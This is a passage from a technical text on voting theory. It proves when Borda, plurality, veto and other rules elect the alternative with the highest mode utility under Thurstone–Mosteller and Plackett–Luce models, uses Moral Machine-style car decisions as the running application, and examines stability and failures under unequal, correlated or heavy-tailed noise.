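That last step has a gap, which consistency closes. For a whole model, dominance means dominance in every finite set that contains both alternatives. So x might fail to dominate y only in some larger set, while the two dominate each other in the available set, and the rule could then elect both.

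Lemma 4.18, on what happens to dominance when alternatives drop out, rules out this case. The margin of y over x is the probability that y ranks above x minus the probability that x ranks above y. It is a sum with one term for each swap pair, the probability of the ranking with y above x minus that of its twin. Since y dominates x, no term is negative, so the margin is zero only if every term is zero. In a consistent model, the margin is the same in every set that contains x and y. If x and y dominate each other in one set, the margin is zero, so they must dominate each other in every such set.

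Under TM and PL, a swap-dominates b exactly when μa ≥ μb. The alternatives that dominate all the others are therefore those with the highest mode utility, and Borda elects exactly those. Noothigattu and colleagues' main theorem for TM and PL covers more rules, but it guarantees only that an alternative with the highest mode utility is among the winners, possibly tied with worse ones. Lemma 4.19 shows that no such tie can occur under Borda.

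The pairing argument applies to any two alternatives, including two that are both far from winning. So the Borda scores rank all the alternatives by mode utility, with equal scores for equal utilities.

The earlier tie between a and b, with strengths of 3, 3 and 1, also shows up in the swap pairs. The rankings abc and bac each have probability 9/28, acb and bca each have 3/28, and cab and cba each have 2/28, so every pair contributes zero. In a system like the one built on Moral Machine data, where μ = w·x, two outcomes tie exactly if they have identical features or if the weights make their differences cancel out. The car's software would have to break a tie between winners by some further means, such as a random draw, and whichever outcome it picks has the highest mode utility in the model.

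### A shorter proof for Borda alone

Borda scores are sums of pairwise win probabilities, and for these the detour through rankings isn't needed. Under both models the probability that x ranks above y is F(μx − μy), where F is a strictly increasing function: Φ for TM, and the logistic function with scale γ for PL. The lead of a over b is then

[F(μa − μb) − F(μb − μa)] + the sum, over every other alternative z, of [F(μa − μz) − F(μb − μz)].

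If μa > μb, every bracket is positive, because F is increasing and its argument is larger in the first term. If μa = μb, every bracket is zero. So Borda scores rank the alternatives by mode utility, ties included, and the alternatives with the highest μ win.

*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) gives this argument in a few lines for any strictly increasing cumulative distribution function F. It scores each item by its average win rate, including a comparison with itself that it wins half the time. This extra comparison doesn't affect the order.

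In the 3:2:1 example, a's lead over b has two parts. The direct contest contributes 3/5 − 2/5 = 0.200, and the contests with c contribute 3/4 − 2/3 = 0.083. They add up to 0.283, which matches the total from the swap pairs.

The two sums agree because the distance σ(b) − σ(a) is 1 plus the number of alternatives between a and b. If we count only the 1 for each swap pair, the differences in probability add up to 1/12 + 1/12 + 1/30 = 0.200, which is the margin in the direct contest between a and b. The remaining 1/12 comes from acb and bca, the only pair with c in the middle, and equals the difference in how a and b do against c. A ranking with c below both or above both counts equally for a and b in their contests with c, so only rankings with c between them contribute to this difference.

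This version also limits how large a lead can be. Alipour and Goyal note that the slope of the logistic function is greatest at zero, where it is 1/(4γ) in the notation used here. If μa exceeds μb by d, each contest with a third alternative adds at most d/(4γ) to the lead, and the direct contest adds at most twice that. The lead is therefore at most m·d/(4γ), so two alternatives that the model rates almost equally will have almost equal Borda scores. With strengths of 3 and 2, d is ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405, so for three alternatives and γ = 1 the limit is 0.304, close to the actual lead of 0.283.

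The proof doesn't need the function F or mode utilities. It only needs the alternatives to have some order in which a better one beats any third alternative at least as often as a worse one does. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) calls this property strong stochastic transitivity and traces it to the psychology literature. Shah and Wainwright point out that ordering alternatives by their scores agrees with any such order. Since the property allows equality, two alternatives with different places in the order may have equal scores.

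The sum must include every rival. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) confirms that the Borda order matches the model's own order when every pair is available, and adds that the two can differ if some pairs are missing, even when the model is correct. If nobody compared a with c in the 3:2:1 example, a would collect 0.6 points from its only contest, while b would collect 0.4 + 0.667 = 1.067 from two and finish first. Dividing by the number of contests would put a back in first place here, but it doesn't always work, because some alternatives may have faced weaker rivals than others. A learned model avoids the problem because it supplies a probability for every pair, including pairs that no voter has seen.

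### Rules that depend on whole rankings

For ten alternatives, the short proof compares a and b using nine brackets, while the pairing proof needs 1,814,400 swap pairs. The short proof also assumes less about the noise, because it doesn't use the density inequality. But the pairing proof also applies to rules whose winners can't be calculated from pairwise probabilities.

*Voting Rules* (Endriss, 2024) describes Peter Fishburn's classification of rules by the information they require. Some rules require only the winner of each pairwise contest. Borda also requires the size of each win. Other rules require still more, such as Dodgson's, which counts the swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to make a candidate beat all its rivals. Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2025) call a rule margin-based if it always gives the same outcome for two elections with the same head-to-head margins, as Borda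 does.

Pairwise probabilities alone don't determine the plurality winner. In a profile that is half abc and half cba, and in one that is half bac and half cab, every pairwise contest is a 50–50 tie. Borda therefore elects all three alternatives in both, but plurality elects a and c in the first and b and c in the second. A proof that starts from pairwise probabilities can't distinguish these profiles. Swap-dominance compares the probabilities of complete rankings, so it can be used with any rule, and Lemma 4.19 then applies to every rule that meets the strong condition.

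The Copeland rule, which elects the alternatives that beat the most rivals by a majority, also meets the strong condition. If a swap-dominates b, it does at least as well as b against every third alternative, and it beats b outright when the dominance is one-sided, while mutual dominance leaves them tied by symmetry. (Shah and Wainwright use the name Copeland for counting individual comparisons won, which is Borda's method.)

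Fioravanti and colleagues extend Lemma 4.19 to majority dominance and to position dominance, which compares alternatives' chances of ranking in the top k. They show that if a consistent model's majority comparisons form a complete and transitive order, eight more rules, including Dodgson's, elect exactly the alternatives that beat or tie with every other. TM and PL meet these conditions, since a ranks above b at least half the time exactly when μa ≥ μb. All eight rules therefore elect the alternatives with the highest mode utility, as Borda does. In the profile with weights in elevenths, however, the winner depends on the rule, because a beats both rivals by a majority while b has the better set of positions.

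## Testing plurality and other positional rules

Borda is not the only positional rule with a guarantee, though its proof can give that impression. The 2017 work by Noothigattu and colleagues adds to the impression. It proves a theorem about shrinking sets of options that names only Borda and Copeland, and in one of its examples plurality elects a dominated alternative alongside the one that dominates it. Plurality does deserve its poor reputation on arbitrary profiles. Suppose 40% of voters hold the ranking abc, 35% hold bca and 25% hold cba. Plurality elects a, even though 60% of voters prefer b to a and 60% prefer c to a. Borda elects b, which scores 1.35 against 0.85 for c and 0.80 for a.

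Neither profile could come from a single TM or PL model. Under such a model, every positional rule with unequal points agrees with Borda. This result follows largely from a general theorem about voting rules, but it also relies on the strictness of the swap pairs.

### Monotonicity, neutrality and Lemma 4.4

The general theorem applies to rules with two properties. A rule is monotonic if, whenever some voters move a winner up their rankings and keep everything else in the same order,

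- that alternative still wins;
- every alternative that lost before still loses.

A rule is neutral, as Borda is, if it treats all alternatives alike.

Every positional rule has both properties. When a moves up in a ranking, it gets at least as many points as before, and each alternative it passes drops one place, so no rival's score can rise. The rule is also neutral because the points an alternative gets depend only on its place in each ranking.

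Lemma 4.4 of the 2017 work shows that any monotonic and neutral rule is swap-dominance-efficient, so if a swap-dominates b, the rule never elects b without also electing a. The proof assumes the opposite and moves weight around in the profile until it reaches a contradiction.

The example with strengths of 3, 2 and 1 shows how this works. Alternative a swap-dominates b there, so suppose that some monotonic and neutral rule elects b but not a. The ranking acb has probability 1/6 and its twin bca has 1/12, an excess of 1/12. For voters with this excess weight, make two moves:

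1. Move b up until it is directly below a, which turns acb into abc. Since b was a winner and has moved up, b still wins and a still loses.
2. Move a down to the place b has left, which turns abc into bca. Alternative a still loses. If it won now, moving it back up would have to leave it a winner, but it was losing before it moved down.

The ranking abc has 1/12 more weight than bac, and cab has 1/30 more than cba. Both abc and cab already place b directly below a, so only the second move is needed. After all the moves, each ranking has the weight its twin had at the start, so the new profile is the old one with a and b exchanged. Since b won in the old profile, a must win in the new one by neutrality. This contradicts the fact that a has lost at every step.

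The argument needs dominance because weight must move only from rankings with a above b to their twins. If some ranking with b above a had more weight than its twin, completing the exchange would move a up for some voters, and monotonicity allows a to start winning when it moves up.

Theorem 4.7 applies this to a whole model. Under a swap-dominance-compatible model, any finite set contains an alternative a that dominates all the others. An efficient rule always elects a, because it must elect at least one alternative, and if it elects any other, it must elect a too. Theorem 4.1 is the special case for TM and PL, where any monotonic and neutral rule elects every alternative with the highest mode utility, though it may elect others too.

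Noothigattu and colleagues list all positional rules, including plurality and Borda, among the swap-dominance-efficient rules, along with Copeland, maximin and Bucklin. They argue that the choice among these rules doesn't matter, because an alternative with the highest mode utility is an acceptable winner under all of them.

Few well-known rules fall outside the theorem. *Properties of Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2015) describes monotonicity as easy to satisfy for rules that pick a single winner, and names Dodgson's rule and the single transferable vote (STV) among the few prominent exceptions. STV repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places and recounts the ballots without it, until one is left. Monotonicity is only a sufficient condition, so a rule without it can still elect the right alternative. Dodgson's rule does so under TM and PL by the majority argument of Fioravanti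 and colleagues, and STV does so for a reason that depends on how plurality behaves.

### How little ordinary efficiency requires

A rule that always elects every alternative is neutral and monotonic, so Theorem 4.1 applies to it. The second half of monotonicity holds because the rule has no losers. The best alternative is always among the winners, but the rule is useless for making a decision. It is the positional rule that gives every place the same number of points. *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) includes it in a classification of positional rules as the "Trivial rule". Other definitions of positional rules exclude it by requiring first place to earn more points than last place.

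Less artificial rules can have the same problem. For example, the rule that elects every alternative with at least one first place in the profile is monotonic and neutral, and a committee of five could sensibly use it to draw up a shortlist. But under TM and PL every alternative has some chance of coming first, so the rule elects all of them.

Bucklin, a serious voting rule, can also fail in this way, even though it is on Noothigattu and colleagues' list. An alternative's Bucklin score is the smallest k for which more than half of the voters place it in their top k, and the rule elects the alternatives with the lowest score. In a PL model where alternatives a, b and c have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, their probabilities of coming first are 0.444, 0.333 and 0.222, so none has a majority at k = 1. Their probabilities of finishing in the top two are 0.794, 0.695 and 0.511, so all three pass one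 half at k = 2. Bucklin therefore elects them all, although a is twice as strong as c.

Some versions of Bucklin break such ties by comparing the sizes of the majorities, and alternative a would then win alone. Without that step, Theorem 4.1 holds but doesn't narrow the choice. The theorem doesn't establish whether a rule is decisive, so for plurality and the other positional rules we have to look at the scores.

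### The pairing argument with other points

A positional rule gives α_j points for place j, with α never increasing down the ranking. The pairing argument for Borda carries over once these points replace the distance between a and b. For each ranking σ with a above b and its twin σ′, the pair adds

(α_σ(a) − α_σ(b)) · (π(σ) − π(σ′))

to a's lead, where α_σ(a) is the number of points for a's place in σ. If a swap-dominates b, neither bracket is negative, so a scores at least as much as b under every positional rule.

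If the points strictly decrease from each place to the next, the first bracket is always positive. One swap pair with a strict difference in probability is then enough to put *a* ahead. The rest of the Borda argument applies unchanged, so the rule meets the strong condition. *Obvious Manipulability of Voting Rules* (2021) calls such rules strict. They include Borda and the harmonic rule, which gives points of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

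When a rule gives equal points for neighbouring places, some pairs contribute nothing. Plurality gives 1 point for first place and 0 for the rest, so the first bracket is zero unless a is first in σ. Veto, also called antiplurality, gives 1 point for every place except the last, so the first bracket is zero unless b is last. The k-approval rule gives 1 point for each of the top k places, so a pair contributes only if a is in the top k and b isn't.

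| Rule | Swap pairs that affect a's lead over b | Share of all pairs with ten alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | All | 100% |
| 5-approval | a in the top five, b outside it | 56% |
| Plurality | a first | 20% |
| Veto | b last | 20% |

With three alternatives, we can write every non-constant positional rule as one formula. Adding the same number to all the points or multiplying them by a positive constant never changes the winner, so we can set the points to 1, t and 0, with t between 0 and 1. Plurality has t = 0, Borda has t = 1/2 and veto has t = 1. The lead of a over b is then

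(1 − t) · [π(abc) − π(bac)] + [π(acb) − π(bca)] + t · [π(cab) − π(cba)].

Plurality gives no weight to the pair with c first, and veto gives no weight to the pair with c last. A rule can't separate a from b if the only strict difference is in the pair it leaves out.

Example 4.15 of the 2017 work has its only strict difference between a and b in the pair with c first. The probabilities are 0.35 for abc, 0.35 for bac and 0.1 each for cab, acb and bca, while cba has probability zero. Swap-dominance gives a complete order, with a above b and b above c. Alternatives a and b each come first with probability 0.45, so plurality elects both. Under Borda,

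- a scores 2 × 0.45 + 0.35 + 0.1 = 1.35;
- b scores 2 × 0.45 + 0.35 = 1.25;
- c scores 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.40.

Borda elects only a. Veto does too, because a comes last with probability 0.1 and b with probability 0.2. In the formula with t, a's lead over b is 0.1t, which is zero only for plurality (t = 0).

Veto fails when the only strict difference is in the pair of rankings with c last. Suppose abc has probability 0.5, bac has 0.3, and acb and bca have 0.1 each. Then a and b each come last with probability 0.1, so veto elects both. Under Borda, a gets 2 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5 points and b gets 2 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3. Under plurality, a also leads, by 0.6 to 0.4. In general, a's lead over b is 0.2(1 − t), which is zero only for veto.

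In both examples the flat rule elects a, as expected from Theorem 4.1, but it also wrongly elects b. Plurality and veto are swap-dominance-efficient but not strongly so.

### Under TM and PL every swap pair is strict

Each of these failures depends on an exact tie. In Example 4.15, abc has the same probability as bac, and acb has the same probability as bca, even though a is better than b. Under a TM or PL model with μa > μb, such ties can't occur, because the density inequality implies π(σ) > π(σ′) for every ranking σ with a above b.

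Suppose a positional rule's points aren't all equal. Since the points never increase down the ranking, first place earns more than last place. A swap pair with a first and b last therefore has a positive first bracket, and its second bracket is positive too. No pair adds a negative amount, so a's score is strictly higher than b's. If μa = μb, every pair adds zero and the scores are equal.

This is true of any two alternatives, so every non-constant positional rule ranks the alternatives by mode utility and elects exactly those with the highest μ. A designer who has fitted a single TM or PL model therefore gets the same decision from plurality, Borda, veto, the harmonic rule and k-approval (for k less than the number of alternatives).

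The scores for the two running examples confirm it.

| Model | Rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL, strengths 3, 2 and 1 | Plurality | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| PL, strengths 3, 2 and 1 | Veto | 0.850 | 0.733 | 0.417 |
| PL, strengths 3, 2 and 1 | Borda | 1.350 | 1.067 | 0.583 |
| TM, mode utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 | Plurality | 0.630 | 0.272 | 0.097 |
| TM, mode utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 | Veto | 0.903 | 0.728 | 0.370 |
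| TM, mode utilities 1, 0.5 and 0 | Borda | 1.533 | 1.000 | 0.467 |

In every column, the Borda score is the sum of the plurality and veto scores. This always holds with three alternatives, because Borda's points (2, 1, 0) are the sum of plurality's (1, 0, 0) and veto's (1, 1, 0).

STV now follows as well. In each round it eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, which under TM and PL is the one with the lowest mode utility. Because both models are consistent, the remaining alternatives keep their mode utilities, and the next round works in the same way. The best alternative is the last one left. In the PL example, c goes out with 1/6 of the first places, and a then beats b by 3/5 to 2/5. (If several alternatives tie for the highest mode utility, STV has to break the tie to reduce them to one.)

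The agreement depends on all alternatives being equally noisy and all voters following the same model. Plurality can elect a worse alternative when some alternatives are noisier than others, and it does worse than Borda in the mixed voter populations that Alipour and Goyal study.

### Estimating the scores from a sample of ballots

The choice of rule matters again if someone estimates the scores from a sample of rankings instead of computing them exactly. In the 3:2:1 example, a's average lead over b is 0.167 points per ballot under plurality and 0.283 under Borda, but Borda's lead also varies more from one ballot to the next. The number of ballots a rule needs is roughly proportional to the variance of the lead divided by the square of its average. By this measure, plurality needs about 39% more ballots than Borda for the same chance of putting a ahead of b, and veto needs about 42% more.

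With many alternatives the difference can be enormous, at least for recovering the whole order. *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) studies this for the Mallows model, which starts from a true ranking instead of utilities. A voter compares every two alternatives, gets each comparison right with the same probability p > 1/2, and starts again if her answers form a cycle. Swapping two correctly ordered alternatives in a ranking adds at least one disagreement with the true ranking, so it divides the ranking's probability by at least p/(1 − p). Every swap pair is therefore strict, just as under TM and PL, and every non-constant positional rule recovers the true order if the ranking probabilities are known exactly.

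A plurality count reaches that order very slowly, though. The probability of coming first is multiplied by (1 − p)/p with each step down the true ranking. If p is 0.6 and there are 30 alternatives, the second-worst comes first on about four ballots in a million, and the worst on fewer still. A plurality count can separate these two only if at least one of them comes first on some ballot. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that the number of ballots required for plurality grows at least exponentially with the number of alternatives. For Borda, they prove an upper bound that grows only a little faster than the square of the number of alternatives.

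This comparison tests recovery of the full ranking, which requires plurality to separate alternatives that almost never come first. Caragiannis and colleagues cite earlier work by Chierichetti and Kleinberg on the easier task of identifying one correct alternative, where plurality came fairly close to the best possible rule. A system that computes μ = w·x for each option and picks the largest doesn't count ballots, so these issues don't arise for it.

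### Position dominance

Positional rules depend only on where each alternative finishes, not on which alternatives are above or below it. Position-dominance uses only this information and applies to more profiles than swap-dominance does. Let s_k(a) be the probability that a finishes in the top k places. An alternative a position-dominates b if s_k(a) ≥ s_k(b) for every k. Caragiannis and colleagues introduced position-dominance with a strict inequality for every k below m, and Fioravanti and colleagues adapted it to allow ties.

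A positional score depends on the profile only through these probabilities. Caragiannis and colleagues rearrange it into a sum over the gaps between neighbouring places,

score of a = α_m + the sum, over k from 1 to m − 1, of (α_k − α_(k+1)) · s_k(a).

Every gap is 1 under Borda, so the Borda score of a is s_1(a) + s_2(a) + … + s_(m−1)(a). Each term s_k(a) is the k-approval score of a, from plurality at k = 1 to veto at k = m − 1. The table above shows the Borda scores for m = 3.

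Fioravanti and colleagues use the same idea to prove two results like those for swap-dominance. Every positional rule is efficient with respect to position dominance because no gap is negative. A rule with strictly decreasing points is strongly efficient because every gap is positive, so a strict advantage at any k gives a strictly higher score. They write out the proof for three alternatives, and the formula with gaps extends it to any number of alternatives.

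One of their examples shows that position dominance can order alternatives that swap-dominance doesn't. Three voters hold the rankings abc, acb and cba. Swap-dominance doesn't order a and b, because cba has weight 1/3 and cab, the same ranking with a and b swapped, has none. But a is in first place for two voters, c for one and b for none, and each alternative is in the top two for exactly two voters. Position dominance therefore puts a above c and c above b. Any rule with strictly decreasing points elects a alone, and so does plurality. Veto elects all three, since each comes last once.

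If a rule has only one positive gap, a strict advantage at that k is enough to give a a higher expected score than b, and the strict version of position dominance makes the advantage strict at every k. This is a second reason that flat points don't stop a rule from picking the best alternative under TM and PL. The difference s_k(a) − s_k(b) is the sum of π(σ) − π(σ′) over the swap pairs with a in the top k and b outside it. If μa > μb, every term is positive, so a is strictly more likely than b to finish in the top k, for every k.

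Position dominance can disagree with majority comparisons, however. In the earlier profile with weights in elevenths, alternative b has more first places than the majority favourite a (5/11 against 4/11) and is more often in the top two (9/11 against 8/11). Every non-constant positional rule elects b, while Copeland elects a. Caragiannis and colleagues use this profile to prove that no voting rule can always follow both the position-dominance order and the majority order when each is complete. Under TM and PL, both orders match the mode utilities, so a rule can follow both.

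### Stability when options disappear

A car that makes many decisions will face overlapping sets of options, and its choices should be consistent across them. Suppose that it would choose x from five manoeuvres, and that two of the other four then become impossible. If x is still available, switching to a different manoeuvre would look arbitrary. Noothigattu and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call stability. Let f(A) be the set of winners from A, and let B be a smaller set taken from A. If at least one winner from A is still in B, stability requires

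f(B) = f(A) ∩ B,

so the winners from B are exactly the old winners that are left. They relate this to contraction and expansion, two older conditions in the work of Amartya Sen. The definition covers the removal of options but not changes to them. Fioravanti and colleagues illustrate stability with a car that should make the same decision with three passengers as with two, but changing the number of passengers alters the features of the options, which this condition doesn't address.

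Borda isn't stable on arbitrary profiles. In Example 4.13 of the 2017 work, half of the weight is on the ranking x, u, v, y, w and the other half is on y, w, x, u, v. The Borda scores are 3 for x, 2.5 for y, 2 for u, 1.5 for w and 1 for v, so x wins. Removing u and v leaves the rankings x, y, w and y, w, x. The scores are then 1.5 for y, 1 for x and 0.5 for w, so y wins, although no voter has changed their ranking of x and y. The two tie head to head, and x was ahead only because every voter preferred it to u and v. The Copeland winner also changes from x to y.

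Theorem 4.20 gives conditions that prevent this. If the model is consistent and swap-dominance-compatible, and the rule is strongly swap-dominance-efficient, their combination is stable. The proof relies on two facts. The winners from any set are exactly the alternatives that dominate everything else in it (Lemma 4.19), and dominance between two alternatives doesn't depend on which others are available (Lemma 4.18).

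One direction of Lemma 4.18 follows from adding up ranking probabilities. If a swap-dominates b in the larger set, each ranking with a above b is at least as probable as the same ranking with a and b swapped. Removing alternatives merges some of these rankings and adds their probabilities. The swapped rankings merge in the same way, so the inequality still holds in the smaller set. The other direction relies on completeness and on the margin between two alternatives being the same in every set.

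Suppose, then, that at least one winner from A is still in B, and call it d.

- Any old winner left in B dominates everything in A. It therefore dominates everything in B, so it wins from B.
- Any winner from B dominates d, since d is in B. But d dominates everything in A, so by transitivity the winner from B does too, and it was already a winner from A.

The two sets of winners are therefore the same. Theorem 4.12 applies this to Borda and Copeland under TM and PL.

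Both conditions matter. In Example 4.13 the rule meets the strong condition but the model isn't compatible, because neither x nor y swap-dominates the other. In Example 4.15 the model is compatible but plurality doesn't meet the strong condition. With all three alternatives available, plurality elects a and b. Without c, a much weaker alternative, the probability of ab is 0.35 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.55 and that of ba is 0.45, so plurality elects only a. Borda elects only a, with or without c.

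A complete order by position dominance doesn't guarantee stability, because the order can change when options are removed. In the earlier example of two voters with the rankings abc and bca, Borda elects b, but it elects both a and b once c is removed. Fioravanti and colleagues therefore assume that the order is the same in every subset of options when they prove stability for rules with strictly decreasing points.

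Plurality is also stable under TM and PL, though Theorem 4.12 doesn't mention it. It elects exactly the alternatives with the highest mode utility in any set. If some alternatives are removed but at least one winner remains, the highest mode utility is unchanged, so the new winners are exactly the old winners that remain. The same reasoning applies to veto, the harmonic rule and any other positional rule whose points are never all equal when there are two or more alternatives.

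A fixed k-approval rule doesn't meet that last requirement. With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, 2-approval is the same as veto and elects a. If c then becomes unavailable, every voter approves both a and b, so they tie and the rule elects both. A designer using k-approval in a system like the Moral Machine car would have to lower k as the number of options falls, to 1 when two options are left.

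## What happens when the noise assumptions fail

Under TM and PL, the noise for each alternative is independent and comes from the same distribution. Real judgments may not meet these conditions, because people can find one option much harder to judge than the rest, or make the same mistake about two options that have something in common. Some of these departures break the guarantee for Borda, some break it only for plurality, and some break it for neither.

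### Unequal variances

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone gave each item its own dispersion, the standard deviation of its perceived value. The TM model is the simplest of his five versions and assumes that all the dispersions are equal. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, he treats equal dispersions as obvious for brightnesses, line lengths and lifted weights, but expects dispersions to vary considerably when people say which nationalities they would rather associate with. Deciding who should survive a car accident looks more like choosing between nationalities.

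For independent Gaussian utilities with standard deviations σx and σy, the pairwise probability becomes

P(x above y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

The denominator now differs from pair to pair. If an alternative has a large spread, it wins close to half of its comparisons with each of the others, however good or bad it is.

Plurality is the first rule to perform worse. Suppose a has a mean of 0.2 and almost no noise, while b and c both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10.

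| Rule | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 0.258 | 0.371 | 0.371 |
| Veto | 0.758 | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| Borda | 1.016 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

Alternative a comes first only when b and c both fall below 0.2. Each does so with probability 0.508, so a comes first with probability 0.508² ≈ 0.258. It comes second half the time, which earns it nothing under plurality, and plurality would keep electing b or c until a's mean reached about 1.95. Borda elects a because it depends only on an alternative's average place, which is 1.984 for a and 2.008 for each of the others.

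If first, second and third place earn 1, t and 0 points, a wins only when t is above about 0.452. Borda, with t = 0.5, is fairly close to this threshold but still elects a. The harmonic rule, which is equivalent to t = 1/4, elects b and c.

Veto has the opposite bias. If a's mean drops to −0.2, a becomes the worst alternative, but it comes last with probability only 0.258, against 0.371 for each of the others. Veto therefore elects a, while Borda correctly ranks b and c above a, by 1.008 to 0.984. Real elections show a similar pattern. *An empirical study of some election systems* compared voting systems on five elections and found that, in each one, their results could be placed along a single scale closely related to the weight each system gives to the variance of a candidate's rankings.

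Borda fails when the best alternative is the noisy one. Let a have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10, and let b and c have means of 0.9 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. Then

- a beats b with probability 0.504 and c with probability 0.540, so it scores 1.044;
- b beats a with probability 0.496 and c almost always, so it scores 1.496;
- c scores 0.460.

Borda elects b. Relative to b, a gains 0.008 from their direct contest but loses 0.460 from the contests with c. Both a and b are much better than c on average, but b has little noise and almost always beats c, while a has so much noise that it beats c only 54% of the time. The shorter proof for Borda assumed that the same increasing function F applies to every pair, but here the function for b against c is much steeper than the one for a against c.

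Plurality narrowly elects a, by 0.504 to 0.496. Alternative c almost never comes first, so the count is effectively a contest between a and b. As the previous example showed, plurality's success here is due more to luck than to merit.

Borda still elects b when the noise is less extreme. With the same three means and standard deviations of 1 for a and 0.5 for b and c, b wins by 1.363 to 1.350.

Fitting a utility model first doesn't remove the problem. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study comparisons that depend on unobserved factors, including random noise in a person's judgment. They prove that, whatever process generated the comparisons, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks the alternatives by Borda score.

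For the example with the noisy a, such a fit gives utilities of about 0.89 for a, 1.59 for b and 0 for c. It predicts that b beats a 67% of the time, but the true figure is just under 50%. Borda then elects b, the alternative with the highest fitted utility, as guaranteed, but the fitted utility is wrong.

Majority comparisons do better. With Gaussian noise, the argument of Φ is positive whenever μx > μy, so the better of two alternatives wins more than half of their direct comparisons, whatever the variances. Copeland therefore elects a in both examples where a is best.

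This relies on the noise being symmetric. Nguyen notes that if the noise is independent but differs in kind between alternatives, even the majority order may be inconsistent. Suppose x is always worth 2, y is worth 4 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise, and z is worth 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Then x beats y 60% of the time, y beats z 64% of the time, and z beats x 60% of the time.

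Skewed noise also makes it less clear what "best" means. A Gumbel variable with a mode of 0.2 and a scale of 0.1 has a mean of about 0.26, while one with a mode of 0 and a scale of 1 has a mean of about 0.58. The variable with the higher mode has the lower mean, which can't happen under PL.

### Correlated utilities

Equal variances are not enough if some utilities move together. Suppose outcomes b and c both harm the same pedestrian, and c also harms somebody else. A voter who underrates the harm to that pedestrian will overrate both outcomes at once. This mistake changes how b and c compare with a, but not how they compare with each other. In general, the variance of a difference is

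σx² + σy² − 2ρσxσy,

where ρ is the correlation between the two utilities. Thurstone's full law contains this term too.

For example, suppose every alternative keeps TM's variance of 1/2, and the means are 0.55 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c. Suppose also that b and c have a correlation of 0.98 and a is independent of both. The difference between b and c then has a variance of 0.02 instead of 1, so b beats c with probability 0.9998. Alternative a beats c with probability 0.709 and b with probability 0.520. The Borda scores are 1.480 for b and 1.229 for a, so Borda elects b. As in the example with the noisy a, the slightly worse alternative wins because it beats c more reliably.

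This kind of correlation is hard to avoid in a system where μ = w·x. If a voter is uncertain about the weights w, outcomes with similar features will have similar errors. Using independent noise for each outcome assumes that these errors are uncorrelated.

Correlation doesn't affect the result for Borda if it is the same for every pair and the variances are equal, because all the differences then have the same variance and the shorter proof still applies. Frederick Mosteller assumed equal correlations instead of independence in his work on the model.

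### Noise with heavy tails

If the noise is independent and identical for every alternative but isn't log-concave, the density inequality no longer holds for all values. The Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides, is the borderline case. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) calls noise "well-ordered" if it satisfies a strict form of the density inequality, and lists Gaussian and Laplacian noise as examples. However, Laplace noise doesn't always satisfy the strict form. With centres of 1 and 0, perceived values of 5 and 4 are equally likely either way round, since both products of densities are proportional to e^(−8). Laplace noise does satisfy the version with ≥, and it still gives swap-dominance.

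The Cauchy distribution violates the noise assumptions. It looks like a bell curve, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Its density at u is proportional to 1/(1 + (u − μ)²), where μ is the center. Suppose μa = 1 and μb = 0, and a voter perceives a at 5 and b at 3.

- If a has the higher value, the density is proportional to 1/17 × 1/10 = 1/170.
- If b has the higher value, it is proportional to 1/5 × 1/26 = 1/130.

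The higher value is therefore about 1.3 times as likely to belong to b, the worse alternative, as it is to belong to a. A value of 5 is so extreme for both alternatives that the centre hardly affects its likelihood, but a value of 3 is still noticeably more likely with a centre of 1 than with a centre of 0.

Swap-dominance can fail as a result. Suppose a and b face several rivals with very high centres (four are enough if the centres are high enough). Alternatives a and b will take the first two places almost only when both have extreme draws, and b is then slightly more likely to be ahead. The ranking with b first and a second therefore has more weight than the same ranking with a and b swapped.

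Positional rules still elect the right alternative. Each perceived utility is a centre μ plus a random draw. For two alternatives a and b with μa ≥ μb, the proof holds all the draws fixed, then swaps those of a and b instead of swapping their places in the ranking. Since the draws are independent and come from the same distribution, the swap doesn't change their joint probability density.

Compare a's place after the exchange with b's place before it.

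1. Alternative a now has b's old draw on top of a centre that is at least as high, so its utility is at least as high as b's was.
2. The other alternatives, apart from a and b, have the same utilities as before.
3. Before the exchange, b faced a with a's draw. Now a faces b with that same draw, and b's centre is no higher than a's.

So at most as many alternatives are above a now as were above b before. Whenever b was in the top j places, a is in the top j after the exchange. Adding this up over all possible draws gives

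s_j(a) ≥ s_j(b) for every j,

where s_j is the probability of finishing in the top j. This is position dominance, and every positional rule therefore gives a at least as many points as b.

For instance, let the centres be 1 for a, 0 for b and 0.5 for c, with draws of −1, 0.3 and 0. The perceived utilities are then 0, 0.3 and 0.5, so the ranking is cba. If a and b exchange draws, their utilities become 1.3 and −1 while c stays at 0.5, so the ranking becomes acb. Alternative a now ranks first, above the second place that b held before. Swap-dominance would compare cba with cab, but exchanging the draws also moves a above c. The argument therefore constrains the places of a and b but not the whole ranking.

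The inequality is strict if μa > μb and the noise has positive density on the whole real line. In some draws, a and b have almost the same noise, j − 1 other alternatives are above both, and the rest are below both. Then b is in place j + 1 before the exchange and a is in place j after it. Such draws have positive probability for every j from 1 to m − 1, so s_j(a) > s_j(b). Every non-constant positional rule therefore elects exactly the alternatives with the highest centre. STV also elects one of them, by the same argument as under TM and PL.

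With bounded noise, plurality still elects only the best alternatives, because they rank ahead of the others whenever all the noise draws are nearly equal. Veto may also elect a worse one. If a is better than b, but c is so bad that it always comes last, veto ties a and b because neither ever comes last.

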